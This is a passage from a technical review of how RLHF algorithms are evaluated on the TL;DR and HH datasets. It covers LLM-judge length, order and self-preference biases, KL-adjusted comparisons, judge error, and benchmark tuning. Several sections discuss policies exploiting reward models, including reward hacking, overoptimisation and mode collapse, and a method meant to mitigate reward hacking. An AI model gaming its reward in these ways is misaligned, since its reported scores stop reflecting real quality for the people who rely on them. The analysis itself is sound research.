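A reward model can also act as the judge, so researchers can compare its verdicts with an LLM's on the same policies. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) did this on HH for its algorithm, P3O. P3O samples two responses to each prompt and updates the policy using the difference between their rewards. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt therefore has no effect, and the algorithm needs no value function. The paper compared P3O with PPO, the supervised model and an online version of DPO that trained on fresh responses labelled by the reward model.

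| Policy | Average reward | KL (nats) | Average length (tokens) | Objective at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | −0.302 | 9.8 | 80 | −0.79 |
| Online DPO | −0.298 | 12.0 | 89 | −0.90 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.0 | 109 | −0.96 |
| Supervised model | −1.195 | 0 | 113 | −1.20 |

DPO won 49.5% of its comparisons with P3O by proxy reward, but GPT-4 preferred DPO's response only 45.4% of the time. Wu and colleagues concluded that reward-based win rates match GPT-4's only after an adjustment for KL, since DPO had reached the same reward with more divergence. They gave no formula for the adjustment, but the RLHF objective includes one, which is used in the last column. P3O has the highest objective value for any β between about 0.002 and 0.09, which agrees with GPT-4's preference for P3O over each of the others.

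The explanation is plausible because extra KL at equal reward may mean that a policy has begun to exploit the reward model. A bias towards long responses can't explain the result, since DPO's responses were longer than P3O's. But the gap is only about four points, measured with one trained model per method and a few hundred prompts, so it could easily be noise. The experiment suggests that KL carries information about quality that the proxy reward misses, but it doesn't show how large the correction should be.

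### Length on TL;DR and HH

Length bias is the judge bias that matters most on these two tasks, because training changes response length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on both tasks in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The preferred responses in the data were only slightly longer on average than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 on HH and 37.9 against 35.2 on TL;DR. DPO's responses were about twice as long, and lower values of β made them longer still.

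The cause seems to be responses unlike the training data. Length explained little of the variation in DPO's implied reward on the dataset's own responses, but 30–46% of it on responses from the trained policies.

Park and colleagues countered this by replacing the reward r with r − α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens. Rederiving DPO with this reward adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside the logistic function, so the loss gives less weight to pairs in which the preferred response is longer. At a given β, this shortened the responses without significantly changing the win rate, which GPT-4 judged against the dataset's preferred responses. Penalised policies with a low β produced responses about as long as those from ordinary DPO policies with β at 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% better on HH and 15% better on TL;DR. Their KL divergence was also higher, so the two groups were not compared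 at equal KL.

During training on HH, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its responses were already almost twice as long as the supervised model's. After that, only length and KL kept growing. With the length penalty, the win rate rose throughout both epochs and ended higher, with less than 40% of the KL and almost half the length. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO peaked early because it had quickly exploited GPT-4's bias towards long answers. Overoptimisation could produce the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

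Longer responses do not always do better with an LLM judge, however. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, also trained Pythia-2.8B on both tasks and had GPT-4 compare 256 responses from each method with the supervised model's. Their method, SamPO, computes DPO's loss from equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens in the preferred and rejected responses. SimPO uses the average log probability per token and no reference policy. Iterative DPO here means DPO with a reference policy updated during training.

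| Method | HH win rate | HH length (tokens) | TL;DR win rate | TL;DR length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5% | 250 | 61.0% | 54 |
| Iterative DPO | 53.5% | 254 | 73.6% | 67 |
| DPO plus imitation of preferred responses | 86.1% | 41 | 45.7% | 41 |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 15 | 33.3% | 32 |
| SamPO | 82.8% | 113 | 65.7% | 70 |

On TL;DR, the methods with longer summaries generally won more often. On HH, the longest responses did worst, and SimPO, whose replies averaged 15 tokens, won 79% of its comparisons. Where the dataset's preferred response offered to provide some links, SimPO's was only "Sure!" Lu and colleagues thought that these replies often left out necessary content and that forcing GPT-4 to choose one of two responses might explain its verdicts. The supervised model may also have rambled, which would make almost any short reply look good. Whatever the cause, a length correction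 fitted on one task can't be reused on the other.

Both remedies also change the algorithm's objective. SamPO leaves some tokens out of DPO's log ratios, and the length penalty changes the reward. Either method could win more comparisons and still have a larger optimality gap under the original reward and β.

The usual correction at the judging stage is a regression that estimates the win rate at equal length, as in the 2020 summarisation study. This correction can change which method ranks higher. When Lu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on a different dataset, iterative DPO had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than ordinary DPO (12.2% against 10.7%), but its responses were also longer (400 tokens against 372). After the benchmark's length correction, ordinary DPO led by 15.0% to 14.2%.

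### Order, self-preference and second judges

Newer models still have these biases. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes order bias across multiple model families, and a tendency to score longer outputs higher even when the extra text adds nothing. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls length a persistent issue despite the regression used by AlpacaEval, and recommends calibrating the judge's instructions against human experts. In the DPO paper, GPT-4 underrated the supervised model, which shows why this calibration is worth the effort.

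Order bias is the easiest to correct. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It prefers policy X's response both times on 45 pairs and Y's both times on 30, and picks whichever response comes first on the other 25. X's win rate would be 70% if its response always came first and 45% if it always came second. Averaging the two orders gives 57.5%. Randomising the order, as Wu's and Park's teams did, gives the same result on average but with more noise.

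*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) instead counts a win only when the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, and treats the other pairs as ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 57.5% again, but leaving ties out gives 60%, so papers should report how they handle ties. None of these methods shows which response is better in the 25 inconsistent pairs.

Self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output, is harder to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may rate its own text higher when that text really is better. The problem seems smaller on TL;DR and HH, where the competing policies are usually fine-tuned copies of one small model and the judge wrote neither response. But *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites 2025 work suggesting that the bias extends to any text the judge finds predictable.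 If so, an LLM judge could favour a policy's fluent summary over a Reddit author's clumsier one, whatever their content. It could also favour the policy that writes more conventional prose when comparing two policies, and swapping the order of the responses would not correct this.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that source labels can also bias verdicts in either direction, so the judge's instructions should not reveal where a response came from.

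Adding a second judge from another developer gives some protection against one model's preferences. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, which studies systems that look up documents before answering, used GPT-5.1 both to write the answers and to judge them, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 50 queries. The two judges' scores for faithfulness to the documents agreed moderately, though their absolute levels differed. In a separate test, switching to a different judging method changed the ranking of individual configurations but not the broad tiers of systems.

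## Ranking seventeen algorithms at once: the 2025 Google benchmark and current practice

Most papers on RLHF algorithms compare a new method with two or three older ones. In November 2025, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, mostly from Google Research, published a much broader test, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They tuned seventeen algorithms on TL;DR and HH and named IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n cloning (training a model to imitate the best of n sampled responses) as the consistent top performers. The results separate strong algorithms from weak ones but don't support a finer ranking. The paper also gives no KL divergences, so it can't show which algorithm optimises the RLHF objective best.

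### The study it set out to extend

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO is more complicated than RLHF requires. PPO uses clipping to limit large, noisy updates, which are a serious danger when training starts from random weights. But a fine-tuned language model starts out competent, and the Llama model in this study put about 60% of its probability on a single next token in most steps. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in their PPO runs, and removing it did no harm.

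The team therefore went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treated each whole response as one action. REINFORCE changes a response's log probability in proportion to R − b, where R is the reward minus the KL penalty and b is a baseline, such as the average of past rewards. A variant called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples k responses to each prompt and uses the average of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each one. The weight on response j is then

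R_j − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_(i≠j) R_i = (k/(k − 1)) (R_j − R̄)

where R̄ is the average over all k responses. Neither method needs a value function.

The experiments used Pythia-6.9B on both tasks and Llama-7B on HH. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each method's response with the dataset's own summary or preferred response. The table includes RAFT, which trains on the best of k fresh responses.

| Method | TL;DR win rate (Pythia) | HH win rate (Pythia) | HH win rate (Llama) | HH length, Llama (tokens) |
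|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

RLOO beat PPO in every column, by as much as 32 points. On HH, however, PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, which put them at a disadvantage because GPT-4 had to choose the more helpful reply. PPO also reached a lower reward than RLOO, so the judging doesn't fully explain its losses. But replies that short suggest the PPO run went wrong, and the team tried only two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO.

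GPT-4 could also answer "Neither" on HH. If the team counted those answers as non-wins, a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean a policy lost more comparisons than it won.

The win rates come from the checkpoint with the highest reward on test prompts. This rule ignores KL, so it favours a checkpoint further from the reference policy even if the gain in reward is tiny. The paper plots KL only for RLOO and RAFT, trained with k = 2 on HH. At a β of 0.1, the two methods ended at the same KL and RLOO had the higher reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT had a lower reward and a higher KL. RLOO therefore scored higher on the RLHF objective at all four values of β, and this comparison doesn't require a judge. RLOO probably did better because it learns from every response in a group and from the size of the differences between their rewards, while RAFT learns only from the best response.

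### What the Google team ran

Spangher and colleagues thought that the 2024 study had explored too few settings. They ran three tests, starting from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned for each task. Two tests, one on TL;DR and one on HH, used a learned reward model of the same size. The third used TL;DR with a rule-based reward that combined ROUGE with a length penalty. The team completed more than 3,500 training runs, which took over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU processors.

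The list of algorithms doesn't include RLOO, but GRPO is similar. It also samples a group of responses and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. By the formula above, this gives RLOO's weight up to a constant factor, although the original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For the final comparison, a larger Gemma model with 7 billion parameters judged each algorithm's best run against the supervised model on 200 prompts. The paper also gives results from a 2B judge. The table shows the algorithms the team placed at the top and three others. (RSO uses rejection sampling to choose its training responses, and DQN is the standard neural-network version of Q-learning.)

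| Algorithm | TL;DR, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 2B judge | HH, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65% | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 69% | 64% | 69% |
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 64% | 68% | 52% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| RSO | 58% | 61% | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 54% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| DQN | 32% | 35% | 36% | 42% |

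The other nine algorithms scored between 45% and 64% with the 7B judge. (The abstract counts seventeen algorithms, the introduction sixteen, and the table of win rates has eighteen rows.)

The top group is less consistent than the abstract suggests. On HH, IPO did no better than the supervised model, and PPO scored higher than both IPO and best-of-n cloning. Only GRPO, DPO and the two forms of REINFORCE did well on both tasks.

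DPO's 69% came from an online version that collected new preferences during training. Tang and colleagues found that online training has an advantage, so a developer who plans to train on a fixed dataset should not expect the same result.

### How judge errors shrink a lead

Spangher and colleagues estimated their judge's accuracy at 70%. Suppose a judge picks the better response with probability a, and its mistakes don't depend on which policy wrote the response. A policy that is better on a share p of prompts then has an expected win rate of

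w = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) = ½ + (2a − 1)(p − ½)

When a is 0.7, every lead shrinks to 40% of its true size. A true win rate of 60% appears as 54%, and one of 75% as 60%. A policy that was better on every prompt would score only 70%.

The team chose 200 prompts because a standard calculation gave an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. By the sample-size formula applied earlier to KLQ, 200 prompts are enough to detect a true win rate of 60%, but only if the judge makes no mistakes. With this judge's error rate, the chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% falls to about 20%, and the team would have needed around 1,200 prompts to bring it back to 80%. With 200, the experiment could reliably detect only true win rates of about 75% or higher.

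Differences between algorithms are even harder to detect, because both win rates have error. For two algorithms near 65%, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, or somewhat less if the same prompts are hard for both. GRPO's six-point lead on TL;DR is well within that margin, so the table isn't enough to rank the top five. It does show that they beat DQN, and it gives reasonable evidence that GRPO beat this version of PPO.

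Random errors don't fully explain the results, though. If the formula held, a measured win rate of 68% would mean a true win rate of 95%, and five algorithms measured 68% or higher on TL;DR. GRPO's 75% is above the formula's maximum of 70%. Perhaps the judge was right more than 70% of the time on these comparisons, because the pairs used to measure its accuracy were closer in quality or had unreliable human labels. It may also have systematically favoured something in the trained policies' style.

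The two judges' results suggest a systematic preference. A more accurate judge should raise win rates that are above 50% and lower those that are below it, but the 7B judge gave a higher win rate than the 2B judge in 35 of 36 comparisons, including for algorithms that lost to the supervised model. DQN's win rate, for example, rose from 32% to 35% on TL;DR and from 36% to 42% on HH. Correcting for random errors would not remove such a bias.

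### Equal budgets, unequal tuning

The benchmark gave every algorithm the same grid of 27 settings, combining three learning rates, three KL coefficients and three values of a parameter specific to the algorithm. The team chose these parameters after talking to the methods' inventors. This is fairer than the usual practice of tuning a new method carefully and running the old ones with default settings, but an equal number of settings doesn't guarantee equally good tuning.

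The learning rates in the grid were a factor of ten apart. If an algorithm works well only within a threefold range of learning rates, a grid this coarse has about an even chance of missing that range. The benchmark therefore tests how sensitive an algorithm is to the learning rate as much as how well it can perform. That suits the team's aim of helping practitioners choose a method that works without much tuning, but it doesn't show which method would perform best after careful tuning. For most algorithms, the best learning rate was the lowest in the grid, 10⁻⁷, so a lower one might have done better.

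The third parameter was more useful to some algorithms than to others. For GRPO, it was the number of responses per prompt (10, 20 or 50), and more responses give a better baseline but require more computation. For PPO, it was the sampling temperature (1, 1.5 or 2). The grid included none of the three additions that had improved PPO for Xu, Fu and colleagues in 2024. The selected PPO run on TL;DR with the learned reward used a temperature of 2, which is surprisingly high. If a token has a 90% probability at temperature 1 and a hundred others have 0.1% each, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the first token's probability to 23%.

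The selected DPO run on TL;DR had a regularisation weight of 0. In the standard DPO loss, setting β to 0 makes the loss log 2 for every policy, so there is nothing to learn. The benchmark's weight must therefore play a different role from β, but the paper doesn't give the loss the team used.

The rule for choosing the best run matters as much as the grid. Spangher and colleagues used a combination of ROUGE and reward as a first filter. The 2020 summarisation study had found that ROUGE is a poor guide to what people prefer. Reward alone is also risky, because the team reports that some runs reached high rewards through mode collapse, in which a policy gives nearly the same output every time. They show a summary that repeats the fragment "increa" over and over.

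The filter also left the algorithms with different KL coefficients. On TL;DR with the learned reward, the selected GRPO run had a coefficient of 0.3 and the selected run of REINFORCE with baseline had 0.05. If rewards were normally distributed, the optimal policy at 0.05 would have 36 times the KL divergence of the optimal policy at 0.3. If two such policies tied on win rate, we could infer very little about which algorithm came closer to its own optimum.

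Spangher and colleagues suggest that the best algorithms succeed because they regularise less than PPO does, but the experiment's settings don't fit this explanation well. On TL;DR, the selected GRPO and DPO runs both used the largest KL coefficient in the grid, while the selected PPO run used 0.1.

To test the optimisers, the team could have fixed β in advance and chosen, for each algorithm, the run with the highest RLHF objective on validation prompts. Alternatively, it could have published every run. The grid already covered three KL coefficients, so measuring the KL of each finished policy would have given a reward-KL frontier for all the algorithms with little extra work.

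### Win rates without KL in 2026

Papers from 2026 still compare algorithms on TL;DR and HH by win rate alone. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VGF, which adjusts sampled responses instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning. VGF samples a few responses from the reference policy, represents them in a continuous form and moves them in small steps that raise the reward. It then converts them back to text and returns the one with the highest score. It limits the number and size of the steps instead of using a KL penalty.

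Starting from Pythia-2.8B, VGF won 68.1% of comparisons on TL;DR with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO won 61.2%, best-of-n 58.3% and PPO 57.3%. On HH, VGF won 59.0%, DPO 51.5%, best-of-n 49.0% and PPO 45.5%, slightly below the supervised model's 46.2%.

The paper gives no training settings for PPO or DPO, and doesn't say whether the team trained these baselines itself. Its TL;DR figures for both are almost the same as those in the DPO paper, which used a different starting model. Chang and colleagues, who also used GPT-4 as the judge, found the opposite order with Pythia-2.8B. Their TL;DR win rates were 62.3% for PPO and 52.6% for DPO. If the two experiments used the same opponent, VGF's lead over that PPO result would be about six points instead of eleven.

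It is unclear what the models were compared against on TL;DR. The results table labels the opponent "ref", which could mean either the human-written summary or the reference policy, while the text describes a comparison with the initial model. If the opponent was the supervised model, its score of 48.5% is just a tie with itself. If it was the human-written summary, the supervised model was already strong before any RLHF.

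The paper reports no measured KL for any of these policies. It proves a limit on how far VGF can move from the reference policy, but the limit is on the maximum mean discrepancy, not KL. KL would be hard to measure for VGF because the procedure returns a response without assigning it a probability. Xu, Hu and colleagues argue that VGF can find responses the reference policy would almost never give, and consider this an advantage. The RLHF objective would penalise such responses heavily.

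### Other comparisons from 2026

The KL penalty ignores whether tokens have similar meanings. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a Wasserstein distance, which gives a smaller penalty for moving probability between tokens with similar meanings. On TL;DR, with Gemma-2B as the starting model, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained by PPO with a KL penalty in 60.8% of comparisons. On HH the figure was 61.6%.

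Each win rate averages five rounds of 50 prompts, and the leads are about three or four times the reported errors. The team searched a grid of β values for each penalty and reported the best model, but the errors don't include the effect of that selection. The paper shows the KL penalty only on a scale from 0 to 1, so readers can't tell whether the two policies moved equally far from the reference.

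The experiment also shows that the ranking of two policies can depend on the opponent. On HH, a policy trained with the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), beat the supervised model 80.8% of the time, slightly less often than the policy trained with the standard penalty (82.8%). When the two policies were compared directly, the forward KL policy won 56.4% of the time.

Papers now use the HH data for different purposes. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with DPPO, which limits each update in a different way. The experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a finished chat model, and used an existing 8B reward model. DPPO's reward rose faster and ended higher, and the trained model scored 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction. These results aren't comparable with those of a Pythia model that learned to hold a conversation from HH.

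Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage* *Sign Robustness*, used a gold reward model as the judge, as Gao and colleagues had done in 2022. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. For response j, that amount is

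Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

where A_j is the advantage, h_j is the reward model's internal representation of the response and h̄ is the group's average representation. The algorithm multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. If two responses both have an advantage of 0.5 but are at distances of 1 and 5 from the average, then with ε at 0.05 their weights are 0.9 and 0.5. The more unusual response has less influence because its score is easier to overturn.

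SignCert-PO had the highest gold win rate in most settings on TL;DR and on a second benchmark. This setup tests directly for overoptimisation, whereas an LLM judge gives only indirect evidence of it. But the method is designed to depart from the proxy reward, so a higher gold win rate does not mean that it optimises the RLHF objective better.

### A frontier with judged results

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports reward, KL and judged win rates for the same algorithms. It compares PPO with two variants that have a second KL penalty, using the helpfulness part of HH. The variants penalise divergence from both the original reference policy π₀ and the current policy π_t, with weights α and 1 − α, and one of them also keeps PPO's clipping.

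| Algorithm | Average reward | Win rate against the starting policy | Win rate against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Two penalties, no clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Two penalties with clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged responses to 1,000 test prompts, so the margin of error on the last column is about three points for these particular models. The variants also had the better reward-KL frontier, and their advantage grew at higher KL. Wu and colleagues had used the same combination of measures for P3O in 2023, when GPT-4 preferred P3O to PPO in 57.0% of comparisons. Few of the later papers did the same.

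The next table sets the five studies side by side.

| Source | Data and starting model | Measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Hu and colleagues | TL;DR and HH, Pythia-2.8B | GPT-4 win rate | TL;DR: VGF 68.1%, DPO 61.2%, PPO 57.3% |
| Na and colleagues | TL;DR and HH, Gemma-2B | GPT-4 win rate | Wasserstein penalty beats KL penalty 60.8% (TL;DR) and 61.6% (HH) |
| *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* | HH, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Reward curves, AlpacaEval 2 | DPPO reaches a higher reward than GRPO |
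| Ono and colleagues | TL;DR, Pythia and Qwen2.5 | Win rate under a gold reward model | SignCert-PO highest in most settings |
| He and colleagues | HH (helpfulness) | Reward, reward-KL frontier, win rate under Qwen2-72B | Two-penalty variants beat PPO on all three |

He and colleagues explain their result by arguing that PPO's two separate constraints shut out policies with high reward, while the combined penalty lets the policy reach them. The mathematics suggests a different reason. If each round of training found the exact optimum, the next policy would be

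π_(t+1) ∝ π₀^α π_t^(1−α) exp(r/β)

Training stops changing the policy when π_(t+1) and π_t are equal. Setting them equal and solving gives

π ∝ π₀ exp(r/(αβ))

This is the ordinary RLHF optimum with a KL coefficient of αβ instead of β. The policy after each round is also an ordinary optimum, with a coefficient that falls from β towards αβ. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.1 after one round, 0.067 after two and 0.05 in the limit. PPO with a smaller β could target any of these policies.

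With perfect optimisation, PPO and the two-penalty variants would have the same reward-KL frontier. The gap between the measured curves means the PPO runs fell short of the best reward available at their KL, and the variants came closer to it. The second penalty may make training easier, or the PPO baseline may have needed better settings.
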